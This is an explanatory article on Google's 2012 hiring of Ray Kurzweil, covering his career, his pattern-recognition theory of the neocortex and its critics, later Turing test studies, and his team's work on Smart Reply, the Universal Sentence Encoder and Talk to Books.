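# Google's hiring of Ray Kurzweil in December 2012

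## How did Google come to hire Ray Kurzweil, and on what terms?

In December 2012 Google hired Ray Kurzweil, a 64-year-old American inventor and futurist, as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. He was known for inventing machines that read print aloud, recognised speech and imitated a grand piano, and for forecasting that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and that people would later merge with them. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose stated aim was to build human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Because the purchase came after Kurzweil's hiring, it does not show whether Google already had that aim when it hired him. The answer depends partly on how he got the job and what it involved.

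### Kurzweil before Google

Kurzweil was born in New York in 1948. As a teenager he wrote software that analysed the works of classical composers and produced new pieces in a similar style, and in 1965 he played one of these pieces on the American television programme *I've Got a Secret*. He went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and while a student he started a company whose program matched school pupils with colleges. A publisher bought it for $100,000 plus royalties.

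Kurzweil developed his best-known invention at his next company, Kurzweil Computer Products, which he founded in 1974. Scanners of the time could read only a few typefaces, and the company developed the first system that could read any normal one. He decided that its best use was in a machine for blind people, and in January 1976 he presented the Kurzweil Reading Machine, a tabletop-sized device that scanned a page and read it aloud. Profiles tend to credit him with all of the machine's technology. *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2014 profile in the magazine CSQ, lists the first flatbed scanner of its type and the first text-to-speech synthesizer among his innovations, though other laboratories, including Bell Labs, seem to have finished developing both.

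The musician Stevie Wonder, who owned the first production model of Kurzweil's reading machine, complained to him in 1982 that electronic instruments could not match the sound of acoustic ones. Kurzweil founded a company to make synthesizers that could, and its K250 appeared in 1984. Another of his companies released an early speech recognition program in 1987. He eventually sold the reading machine business to Xerox, the synthesizer business to the Korean instrument maker Young Chang, and the speech recognition business to the Belgian speech company Lernout & Hauspie. He stayed on as a consultant to Xerox and Young Chang.

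Kurzweil published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Their forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, the price-performance of information technology doubles every year, according to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*. At that rate, there would be 17 doublings between 2012 and 2029, and a dollar would buy about 130,000 times as much computing.

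Cheap computing is not enough to make a mind, and Kurzweil always claimed that software would keep pace with hardware. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, a Fortune interview, O'Keefe (2013) asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain. "On that question I've consistently said 2029," Kurzweil answered. He thought computers were already better at logic and that humans' remaining advantage was emotional intelligence, such as being funny or expressing love convincingly. He expected that in the 2030s, computers the size of blood cells would enter the brain through the bloodstream and connect it to the internet.

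The last date in the series is 2045, Kurzweil's year for the singularity, when he predicts people will have merged with far more capable machines and life will have changed radically. *Weekend Confidential*, a Wall Street Journal profile (Wolfe, 2014), reports that he forecast a billionfold increase in human intelligence for that year.

Opinion of Kurzweil's work was divided well before Google hired him. In a Bloomberg Businessweek article on the hire, Ashlee Vance quoted Bill Gates's endorsement from the jacket of one of Kurzweil's books, which called him "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". Vance also quoted the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who described Kurzweil's teaching venture, Singularity University, as a mixture of interesting technical work and "very silly woolgathering".

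### Earlier ties to Google

In 2012, Google was a search company that made most of its money from advertising. It also owned the Android smartphone system and spent some of its profits on projects far from search, such as self-driving cars and augmented-reality glasses. Its Google Brain team had been working since 2011 on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Larry Page, one of the two founders, was chief executive.

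Page and Kurzweil had known each other for at least four years, and probably longer. Both sat on an 18-member committee that the US National Academy of Engineering set up in 2006 to choose the great engineering problems of the century. The committee met several times. The academy's *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled*, published in February 2008, lists the committee's 14 choices, including "Reverse-engineer the brain". Their membership is only weak evidence of a shared interest in the brain, since their joint work for the committee, according to Live Science, was on solar energy, and the other members included a former defence secretary and a marine biologist.

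Google then helped fund Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced in early 2009. Despite its name, it was a summer school on a NASA site near Google's headquarters, with a nine-week programme on fast-moving technologies for graduate students and shorter courses for executives. SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), the text of the launch announcement, lists Google as the first "Corporate Founder" and includes a supportive statement from Chris DiBona, who ran Google's open-source programme.

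IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that this status cost $250,000 or more, a sum it considered insignificant for Google and possibly embarrassing to the company's reputation. Vance also reported a gift of more than $250,000, but from Page. The amounts are close enough that this may be one donation, which one writer credited to Google and the other to Page. Either way, it is good evidence that Page liked Kurzweil's ideas enough to support them. It tells us little about Google's research plans, since the school's work was teaching and start-ups.

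### The recruitment

By mid-2012 Kurzweil had drafted *How to Create a Mind*, his book arguing that the human neocortex repeats a single pattern-recognising method that engineers could copy. Page read an early version, and the two met in July. The fullest account of their conversation is in *Deep learning*, an April 2013 article in the Kurzweil Library, an online archive of Kurzweil's press coverage.

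In that account, Kurzweil had come to talk about the book and was not looking for a job. He told Page about a company he hoped to found to build a "truly intelligent computer", one that could understand language, draw conclusions from it and make decisions on its own. It soon became clear that the project would need data and computing power on Google's scale. Page said he could try to arrange some access, but "it's going to be very difficult to do that for an independent company". He suggested that Kurzweil join Google instead.

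Page is quoted as saying that Google could hardly open its data and machines to an outside firm. This obstacle would have applied to any start-up, however well funded. His argument is often shortened to the broader claim that only Google had the resources.

In another account, from CSQ, Kurzweil asked Page to invest, and Page replied, "Why don't you do it here at Google?" The Benton Institute's *Meet Google's futurist-in-chief* also says Kurzweil was seeking investment, for a company that would reverse-engineer the brain, but it has him bringing an advance copy of the book to the meeting, so it is unclear how much Page had read beforehand. The Kurzweil Library's *Enthusiasts and skeptics debate artificial intelligence* (2014) describes years of conversation with Page, whom Kurzweil called "a fan", and does not single out the July meeting. Kurzweil said he had been telling Page that he wanted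 to "re-create the kind of intelligence that humans have" and connect it to very large amounts of data.

These differences are normal when a man tells the same story to several journalists. In every account, Kurzweil approached Page with a project and Page made a counter-offer. As far as anyone has reported, Google was not already looking for someone to lead work on human-level AI.

The details are less certain, because nearly all of them seem to come from Kurzweil. He is the named speaker in the 2014 account of the talks. *Deep learning* and CSQ attribute different quotations to Page, and neither indicates that its writer had spoken to him. Page appears never to have given a public account of the meeting. That is no reason to think Kurzweil invented it, since the job was real and the two men's earlier ties make a friendly private talk quite believable. But Page's reasons for making the offer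 are known only from Kurzweil's recollection, and Kurzweil had an interest in a story where the head of Google reads his book and offers him the means to pursue its ideas.

The news came out on Kurzweil's website on Friday 14 December 2012, according to an archived copy of the site's front page, *Breaking news* (2012). 9to5Google's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (2012) quoted the announcement that he would be "joining Google as Director of Engineering this Monday, December 17", to work on new projects in machine learning and language processing.

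Most of the rest of the statement was about his record. He recalled that in 1999 critics had thought him unrealistic for predicting that self-driving cars and phones that answer questions would arrive within about a decade. Google had since demonstrated the cars, and Android users were talking to their phones. Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* described this as patting himself on the back. He had also picked two successful forecasts out of a great many.

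Some reports, including the Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil now on the job at Google* (2012), credited the announcement to Google, but the company is on record only as commenting on the hire. When the news agency AFP asked about it for *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012), Peter Norvig, Google's research director and a well-known AI researcher, replied, "We appreciate his ambitious, long-term thinking." He added that Kurzweil's approach to problem-solving would be valuable to projects already under way at the company. Later articles quote the phrase from this reply as Google's view. Norvig named no project and mentioned neither the brain nor human-level AI, and his wording suggests that Kurzweil was joining existing work more than starting a programme of his own.

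### The terms

For a few days it was unclear whether Kurzweil would work for Google full-time and where he would be based. Ascione (2012), in *Ray Kurzweil joins Google in full-time engineering director role*, relayed a TechCrunch report. The headline described the job as full-time, but according to the text this was unclear, and Kurzweil might be a consultant and might stay in Massachusetts, where he had long worked. The job did turn out to be full-time, and Vance reported that Kurzweil was moving to California for it.

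When Kurzweil joined Google at 64, it was his first job at a company he had not founded. His years as a consultant to Xerox and Young Chang are only a partial exception, since each had bought a business he built. *Deep learning* quotes him describing the Google position as "the culmination of literally 50 years" of work on artificial intelligence.

Kurzweil and Page agreed on a one-sentence job description: "to bring natural language understanding to Google". Natural language understanding means getting a computer to work with the meaning of ordinary speech or text, beyond matching keywords. The description was much more specific than the December announcement and much less ambitious than the truly intelligent computer discussed at the July meeting. A search company has commercial reasons to want software that can work out what a web page or a query means, so someone with no interest in human-level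 AI could have signed the same description. Kurzweil may well have seen it as the first stage of the larger plan, but it did not commit Google to the later stages.

Google did not publish Kurzweil's salary, budget, staff numbers or contract length. Engadget noted on the day of the announcement that his specific projects were undisclosed, and Silicon UK said Google had given little detail about his role. Vance thought Kurzweil mainly gained money for his work, which he had never really had before, but gave no figure.

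No report clearly names his manager either. Page recruited him personally, and early coverage had him working with Norvig, but neither fact shows whom he reported to. In 2024, MIT Technology Review's speaker biography *Ray Kurzweil* still listed him at Google, by then with the title "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary".

His original title caused a lasting confusion. A director of engineering at Google holds a management rank, and many people hold it at the same time. Outside the company the words sound like the name of a single post, and journalists often took them that way:

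- Tom's Hardware wrote that Google had hired Kurzweil as "its director of engineering".
- Myers, in *Google Brings Ray Kurzweil Aboard to Lead Engineering*, has the mistake in the headline.
- Entrepreneur's *Tech Can Make Immortality a Reality, Says Head Google Engineer* promoted him further.
- The Kurzweil Library lists articles under headlines that make him Google's "chief engineer" and the head of "its engineering lab".

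The Benton Institute item makes a related error that matters more here when it describes him as "heading Google's artificial intelligence efforts". He led one team. Google Brain existed before he arrived, and Norvig was already directing research. Wolfe correctly called him "a director of engineering" in 2014, and Google's 2017 byline for him, "Engineering Director, Google Research", places him inside one division. Readers who rely on the inflated titles will wrongly conclude that Google put the best-known proponent of the singularity in charge of all its engineering or AI.

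*Deep learning* and CSQ also get the start date wrong, putting it in January 2013. Kurzweil's own announcement gave Monday 17 December 2012, AFP repeated that date, and a report published that Monday said he was starting work the same day. The January date may reflect his move to California, though neither article explains it.

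## What did Kurzweil plan to build, and why did some researchers expect it to fail?

Kurzweil's job description did not specify how a computer should work with the meaning of a text, but he had already proposed a method in *How to Create a Mind*, published on 13 November 2012, about a month before he joined Google. The book offers a theory of how people think and a plan for copying the brain's method in software. The product he described to interviewers in early 2013 was more modest than an artificial brain, but he meant to build it on the same ideas, so objections to the book are also relevant to the project.

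### The pattern recognition theory of mind

The theory is about the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which makes up about 80% of the human brain. "It all runs the same algorithm," Kurzweil told O'Keefe. He describes its basic unit as a module of roughly 100 neurons that learns to recognise one pattern, and says about 300 million of these modules are arranged in a hierarchy that forms as a person learns. He acknowledged that the idea of a single algorithm went against much of neuroscience, which holds that different regions use different methods for different jobs.

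When a reader looks at the printed word APPLE, the lowest-level recognisers respond to single strokes, such as a slanting line, an upright or a curve. They send their outputs to recognisers for letters. Two slanting lines that meet at the top, with a bar between them, activate the recogniser for A, and an upright with a loop at its upper right activates the one for P. At the next level, a recogniser for the whole word activates when it receives A, P, P, L and E in that order.

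Above the level of words, the patterns represent ideas rather than shapes. In "she bit into the apple", the word "apple" and its neighbours activate a pattern for eating fruit. In "Apple shares fell", it helps to activate one for a company and its stock price. In this theory, understanding a word means connecting it to the right higher-level patterns, which connect to others in turn, and there is no separate faculty for meaning.

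Signals also travel downwards. If a coffee stain hides most of the last letter, the first four nearly activate the word's recogniser, which then sends a signal to the level below that makes the recogniser for E easier to activate. The reader therefore needs less evidence to see an E than if the letter stood alone.

Much of Kurzweil's evidence comes from introspection. People find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, so he concludes that the brain stores memories as sequences that run one way. They also find it hard to visualise someone they have met only once or twice, which suggests to him that the brain stores patterns rather than pictures. Both observations fit his theory, but they would also fit theories in which vision and language work quite differently. He also cites a finding that connections in the neocortex form a regular grid. This is better evidence of a repeated structure,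 though similar structures could do different things in different places.

### From theory to software

Kurzweil's main tool was the hidden Markov model, which he had used in his speech recognition work. Such a model treats a computer's observations as the products of a chain of states that the computer cannot observe. In speech, the observations are slices of recorded sound, and the hidden states are the units of language the speaker was producing. The model learns from examples how likely each state is to follow the one before and how likely each state is to produce a given observation. To interpret a recording, the software looks for the chain of states with the highest combined probability.

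In the case of the stained word, suppose an F would leave the visible marks with probability 0.6 and an E with probability 0.4. Suppose also that after A, P, P and L, the model gives E a probability of 0.95 and F a probability of 0.001. Multiplying each letter's two probabilities gives 0.38 for E and 0.0006 for F, so the software reads an E, although the marks alone favour an F.

In a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a state can contain a smaller model. For example, the state for a word can contain a model of its letters, and the state for a letter can contain a model of its strokes. Kurzweil wanted this hierarchy to organise itself from examples. He would tune its settings with a genetic algorithm, which generates many variants, keeps the ones that perform best and recombines them to make the next batch.

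Deep learning also uses layers, but it trains them differently. A neural network usually starts with random connection strengths, and training adjusts all the layers together, a little at a time, to reduce the error in the final output. Nobody assigns a pattern to a particular unit, and a single concept is often spread across many units. In Kurzweil's design, each recogniser stands for a definite pattern, and the system learns one or at most two levels at a time. In his book, Kurzweil showed little enthusiasm for neural networks and favoured the methods that had worked in his own companies. The Google Brain team had already committed to neural networks before he joined Google.

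An artificial neocortex would also need to be taught. In *How to Make a Mind*, a magazine excerpt from the book, Kurzweil (2013) proposed starting with networks already trained to recognise speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read documents to learn roughly one conceptual level and reread them to learn the next, much as people get more from a text on rereading it. The English Wikipedia alone had about 4 million articles it could read.

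Kurzweil wanted to add abilities that brains lack. A "critical thinking module" would constantly compare the system's ideas and look for contradictions. When it found a contradiction, it would search for evidence that one of the ideas was wrong or, better, for a higher-level idea that explained both. Another module would take open questions in one discipline and look for solutions in others. The software would also draw on precise, organised knowledge, as the answer engine Wolfram|Alpha does when it calculates answers from data its staff have checked.

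The modules are the least developed part of the plan. The excerpt describes what they would achieve but gives little detail about how. A program must already understand two passages fairly well to notice that they contradict each other, so the critical thinking module depends on the same ability that the rest of the system was supposed to provide.

### The project he described at Google

In *Q&A* (2013), a January interview, Kurzweil said he wanted Google's computers to read billions of web and book pages for meaning, "at least on some level", and to understand users' questions in the same way. Someone who writes an article, he said, is "not just creating a bag of words". The phrase refers to a common way of handling text, in which software records which words a page contains but ignores their order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same.

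He planned to use the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of things and the relations between them, which then held about 700 million concepts. It could supply the software with organised facts, as Wolfram|Alpha does in the book's plan. A system that already stored the facts that Apple is a company and has a chief executive and a share price could more easily interpret a sentence about it.

The other part of the plan was to learn about the user. Kurzweil expected search software to eventually answer most questions before anyone asked them, and he called such software a "cybernetic friend". According to *Ray Kurzweil plans to create a mind at Google* (2013), he suggested it could listen to a person's phone calls and read their email to work out what they would want to know.

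Kurzweil had described much the same assistant before his job became public. In a television interview broadcast at the start of December 2012, he imagined software that would follow everything its user read, wrote, said and heard, "if you let it", and offer information when it was needed (recounted in Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*). The interviewer had serious reservations about sharing her thoughts with such a system. Kurzweil had already met Page in July, so the interview does not show whether the idea was his alone.

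Kurzweil concentrated on language partly because he had done most of his own AI work in that field. He also argued that the hierarchy of language closely mirrors the hierarchy of thought, and that a machine able to read could eventually master all the knowledge on the web. His favourite example was Watson, the IBM system that beat two former *Jeopardy!* quiz show champions in 2011 after processing hundreds of millions of pages.

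He also followed the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging a machine by typed conversation. In the usual form of the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Kurzweil thought a machine could not pass without the full range of human intelligence, including humour and emotion, because conversation can turn to any subject. He found it odd that the machine would also need a made-up life story and would have to "dumb itself down considerably", because nobody would mistake something with Watson's knowledge for a person.

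### The objections

Boris Katz, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded to the plan within days, when a journalist who had just written about it for MIT Technology Review asked for his opinion (opening reproduced in EEJournal's *What makes a mind?*). According to *Why Ray Kurzweil's Google Project May Be Doomed To Fail*, a short post on the technology forum Slashdot (moon_unit2, 2013), Katz thought that human intelligence was built on a lifetime of experiencing the world. He thought a simple model of the brain would miss this, even with vast computing power and data.

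Katz knew the engineering well. In the 1980s he had developed START, a system that answered questions in ordinary English, and its ideas had helped Watson win. *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019) gives a fuller version of his argument, without reference to Kurzweil. "We don't leave our babies with an encyclopedia in the crib," he said. Children see and touch things while they hear people talk about them, and each kind of input helps them make sense of the others.

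Katz gave the example of a robot helping someone pack. If its owner says that a book will not fit in a box because "it" is too small, "it" means the box, but if the owner says "too big" instead, "it" means the book. The grammar is the same, so the robot has to know something about how objects fit together. He believed that such common sense was beyond the machines of the time and that statistical learning from text would not lead to real understanding.

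Kurzweil appears not to have answered Katz directly, but Scientific American had asked him a similar question in the December interview. He accepted that the lack of a body was a limitation, but said that people can think about abstract concepts apart from the body, and that a system like Watson has a limited body, since it can speak and display text. He added that a body can be a liability, because it brings aggression and jealousy. This does not really answer Katz's point, because even if adults can think in the abstract, they first learned their concepts as children with bodies. Kurzweil could have argued instead that people with bodies wrote all the text, and that much of what they know about books and boxes can be recovered from it.

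Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, criticised the theory itself in a New Yorker article titled "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind". He thought little in it was new except the name. It resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and even more closely the recent work of the inventor Jeff Hawkins. Marcus wanted to see a working computer model, and he pointed out that people had already built many similar machines, often with poor results. Danaylov (2012), in *Gary Marcus on AI*, interviewed him about the article and about his own theory that the mind is a "kluge", a clumsy assembly of parts that evolution happened to produce. If Marcus is right, looking for a single repeated algorithm is the wrong way to explain thought.

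In the book, Kurzweil acknowledged the similarity to Hawkins's work and argued that hierarchical hidden Markov models were better at detecting patterns. But he had no working artificial neocortex to show. His success with speech recognition was evidence that the technique could handle sequences of sounds, but only weak evidence that it could understand a novel, let alone that the brain uses it.

Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist known for connecting brains to machines, said at a scientific meeting in Boston in February 2013 that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." He argued that the brain's most important features come from unpredictable, non-linear interactions among billions of cells. He compared the brain to the stock market, whose movements nobody can compute in advance, and said that no number of computer chips would produce consciousness.

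This argument seems to me the weakest of the three, because being unable to predict a system doesn't mean we can't build one like it.

Kurzweil similarly observed that even someone who understood every component of Watson could not predict its responses, yet Watson was an ordinary computer program. Nicolelis's objection also had little bearing on the Google project, which needed software that could read usefully, not a conscious machine or a faithful copy of a brain.

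### What has happened since

Katz's objection has been a poor forecast about machines. Large language models are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. They now converse, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, and they easily handle sentences like the one about the book and the box. When Knight asked about an early OpenAI model trained on 8 million web pages, Katz found its output impressive but was not sure what researchers learned from it. Its successors applied the same basic method to far more text. Machines became good with language without learning as children do, though Katz may still be right about children, who learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs.

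Kurzweil was right that software could become very capable by reading, without a childhood or much of a body, but that does not confirm his theory. Language models do not use hierarchical hidden Markov models, and their training adjusts all the layers together. They also developed from the neural networks that he had played down in his book. expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an unofficial outline of his 2024 book, lists the layered neocortex as an inspiration for deep learning. The resemblance is loose, and the success of a layered network is little evidence about whether the brain repeats one algorithm 300 million times.

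Marcus's record is also mixed. Layered pattern recognisers, in the broad sense, now work extremely well, so their poor results before 2012 are now weak evidence against the general idea. But Marcus also demanded a working model of Kurzweil's own theory, and nobody seems to have built one that handles language nearly as well as current systems.

Machines have also passed a version of the Turing test, though in 2023 they were still falling short. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test. The best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human participants. Judges relied mostly on linguistic style and social and emotional traits, which supports Kurzweil's view that the test demands more than logic and knowledge.

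Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the three-party form in two randomised, controlled and preregistered experiments with separate groups of participants. Each judge held five-minute conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. A system indistinguishable from people would therefore win about 50% of the time. The results were:

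| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, used as a baseline | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from an even split. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA despite being vastly more capable, which suggests that much depended on acting like a person. Kurzweil had expected this, writing that a machine would need a fictional life story. Five minutes is also a short time to explore the full range of someone's intelligence, so the result is stronger evidence of convincing imitation than of human-level AI.

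Kurzweil has kept his forecast date of 2029 but has raised the standard a machine must meet. In 2024 Science Friday, an American radio programme, asked whether he still expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029. He said it was still five years away and noted that most people now expected it sooner. *The Singularity Countdown*, Lifeboat Foundation's summary of a podcast interview, reports that by early 2026 he no longer defined human-level AI by the Turing test, which only requires a machine to match an ordinary person. He now requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them.

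The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, also argued that the old test cannot reliably detect human-level AI, and proposed a replacement. Still, the change of test makes Kurzweil's forecast harder to score. He could claim that it came true about four years early by the original measure, at least in a five-minute test, but it remains open under the new one, with three years to go. "I still predict 2029," Kurzweil said in an interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, adding that people would not be convinced in 2026. The Hungarian news site ma.hu, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reported in September 2026 that he was standing by the date.

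He regards the language problem itself as solved. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he said that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done".

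## What did his team at Google produce?

Kurzweil's group at Google is best known for its work on Smart Reply, the email feature that suggests a few short replies. The group also released a free tool for comparing the meanings of sentences and an experimental search engine for books. All of this work relied on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or texts. Related texts have similar lists.

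### The original Smart Reply

Other people at Google created Smart Reply. The paper *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the original system, which ran in Inbox, a Google email app. Kurzweil is not among the paper's 11 authors. The researchers had found that about a quarter of email replies were no more than 20 words or punctuation marks long, so a phone user could often answer with one tap if the software guessed well.

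The original system used an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. After reading an email, the network scored possible replies word by word. For "I'll be there", it estimated the probability that a reply would start with "I'll", then the probability that "be" would come next, and so on, and multiplied these probabilities. Such a network can also write its own replies, but Kannan and colleagues worried about output like "Leave me alone", so they restricted it to a list of approved replies.

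A separate network selected which emails would get suggestions, about 11% of them. A final step ensured that the three suggestions differed in meaning. If someone asked "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the choices included both "Sure, I'll be there" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

By 2016, people were using Smart Reply for 10% of their mobile replies in Inbox. Strope and Kurzweil (2017) put the figure at about 12% in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, a post announcing their own new version. They were describing how use had grown since the original release, not how well the new version had done.

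### The faster version

Word-by-word reading required a lot of computing for a service that handled hundreds of millions of messages a day. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement for the part of the system that chose replies. Kurzweil is the last of the nine authors, and two of the others, Balint Miklos and László Lukács, had also worked on the original.

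The new method first splits a text into n-grams, short sequences of neighbouring words. Each common n-gram has an embedding of 320 numbers, and the system adds these embeddings to represent the text. Adding embeddings of single words alone would ignore word order, the weakness Kurzweil had complained about in 2013. With two-word sequences, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get different sums, because only the first contains "dog bites".

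Summing n-grams still discards some information about word order, but perhaps less than one would expect. In a preliminary experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained a simple network to reconstruct sentences from these sums. Its perplexity was around 1.2, roughly equivalent to choosing between 1.2 equally likely candidates for each word, out of a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands.

The sum for the email then goes through one neural network, and the sum for a possible reply goes through another. Each network produces a new list of 500 numbers. The system scores the pair by taking the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For example, with lists of only two numbers, if the email's list is (2, 1) and a reply's is (1, 2), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Replies with the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score 2 and 1.

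A reply's list does not depend on the email, so Google could calculate the lists for all the approved replies in advance. When an email arrives, the system only has to process it and search for the replies with the highest scores.

To train the networks, the group needed examples of bad replies as well as good ones, and it got them without asking anyone to label them. The software takes a batch of real emails with their real replies. For each email, it treats the true reply as correct and the replies to all the other emails in the batch as wrong. Training then reduces this loss:

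$$\text{loss}=-\frac{\log p_1+\dots+\log p_K}{K},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{e^{s_{i1}}+\dots+e^{s_{iK}}}$$

$K$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $s_{ij}$ is the score of email $i$ with reply $j$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the true reply to email $i$. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and for one email the true reply scores 4 while the other two score 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. The true reply's probability is therefore 54.6 / 64.7, or about 0.84, and this email's loss is −log 0.84, or about 0.17. If the true reply had scored 2 and a wrong one 4, the probability would have been only 0.11 and the loss 2.17. The average loss falls as true replies score higher relative to the others.

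The group also tried a "joint" model, which feeds the email and the reply into a single network. This can capture more complicated relations between them, but the network has to run once for every combination, or 2,500 times for a batch of 50 pairs. The dot-product method processes the 50 emails and 50 replies separately, then computes all 2,500 scores with one matrix multiplication.

### How well it worked

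Henderson and colleagues collected about 300 million pairs of emails and replies and kept 5% for testing. For each test email, the model had to rank the true reply against 99 replies chosen at random, so guessing would put the true one first 1% of the time. With training batches of 25, the joint model ranked the true reply first 49% of the time and the dot-product model 48%. With batches of 50, the dot-product model reached 52%, so having more wrong replies in each batch more than made up for its simpler design.

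These percentages are hard to translate into usefulness. Many of the random replies were probably easy to rule out, but an email can also have several good answers, and the test counted only the one its recipient had sent. The group's live experiments in Inbox are more informative. They measured how often people clicked on a suggestion when they saw some, and how long the system took, both relative to the original Smart Reply:

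| Version | Clicks | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product model makes a shortlist, joint model chooses from it | 67% | 10% |
| Adds a preference for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Adds better sampling of the training data and a two-level network | 104% | 10% |
| Drops the joint model and improves the dot-product model | 104% | 2% |
| Adds a faster approximate search | 104% | 1% |

The low figure of 67% was partly a side effect of the training method. A common reply such as "Yes, I did" appeared in many batches as a wrong answer to somebody else's email, so the model learned to score it too low. For the message "Did you manage to print the document?", the model's suggestions included "It's printed" and "I have printed it". Both are sensible, but people are less likely to click on them than on more generic replies. The group corrected for this by raising the scores of common replies, and the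 suggestions changed to "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't".

The final 104% means that people clicked 4% more often than before. The paper includes no margin of error for this increase, and the wording in its abstract is only "the same quality". The speedup is much more impressive, since the delay fell by a factor of 100 with no loss of clicks.

### The link to Kurzweil's book

Henderson and colleagues cite *How to Create a Mind* and write that they "adopt such a hierarchical structure", referring to the book's theory of the neocortex. Their system has two levels. At the lower level, one network learns to predict the reply from the body of the email alone and another from the subject line alone. The upper level combines their results into a final score.

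Smart Reply otherwise has little in common with the book. Kurzweil had wanted a hierarchy that organised itself, built from hidden Markov models and tuned with a genetic algorithm. In Smart Reply, engineers chose the levels, and the modules are ordinary neural networks. Unlike in his theory, the upper level sends no expectations back down.

The experiments also provide little evidence that the hierarchy helped. The group added it to the live system at the same time as better sampling of the training data, so either could have caused the rise from 88% to 104%. The earlier rise from 67% to 88% came from correcting the bias against common replies, which is unrelated to the neocortex. It seems fair to say the book inspired the design, but Smart Reply did little to test its theory.

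In 2013 Kurzweil had told interviewers that he planned to use the organised facts in the Knowledge Graph, but the project also departed from that plan. The 2017 paper argues against building in explicit, hand-made representations of meaning and prefers to let a network learn its own. It proposes judging understanding by results: "The system shows evidence of understanding when it offers useful responses." This is an easy standard to meet, since a short list of polite phrases would sometimes be useful too. Strope and Kurzweil had somewhat better evidence. They had seen the system find suitable replies that shared no keywords or synonyms with the email, but they did not report how often this happened.

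### The Universal Sentence Encoder and Talk to Books

The group's next major release was meant for other developers. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes software that turns any English sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. Developers could download it for free and use the embeddings for their own tasks, such as sorting customer reviews, without training a language system from scratch. Kurzweil is again the last author, this time of 13.

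The encoder came in two designs. The simpler one averages the embeddings of words and two-word sequences and passes the result through a neural network, much as Smart Reply does with its sums. The other uses the Transformer, a network in which the representation of each word depends on all the other words in the sentence. The Transformer version was usually more accurate but took longer to run, because its computing time grows with the square of the sentence's length. The team trained both on several tasks at once, including the Smart Reply group's task of matching a message to its reply.

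One test was to classify phrases as positive or negative. With 1,000 labelled examples, a classifier using the Transformer version's embeddings was right 84.9% of the time. Networks trained from scratch on the same examples got 67% to 68%, and the best of them needed the full set of about 67,000 to match it. A follow-up, *Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder for Semantic Retrieval* (2019), extended the approach to other languages and included a model that gives a question and its answer embeddings with a high dot product.

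Talk to Books was closer to the project Kurzweil had described when he joined Google. In *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*, Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018) explained that a user could type a question or statement and the software would search more than 100,000 books for sentences that responded to it, without depending on matching keywords. The models had learned what a good response looks like from a billion pairs of sentences that resembled conversation. Semantris, released with it, was a word association game that used the same technology.

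Talk to Books was much more limited than the reading for meaning Kurzweil had planned. It compared sentences one at a time, so a sentence could look like a good answer only because it was out of context, as he and Bernstein acknowledged. It did not combine what different books said or check whether they were right. According to the World Economic Forum's *Google’s new AI scans thousands of books to answer your questions* (2018), the results ranged "from goofy to profound", and Kurzweil did not intend the tool to replace keyword search. Google AI's *Talk to Books* (2018) still called it experimental in September 2018.

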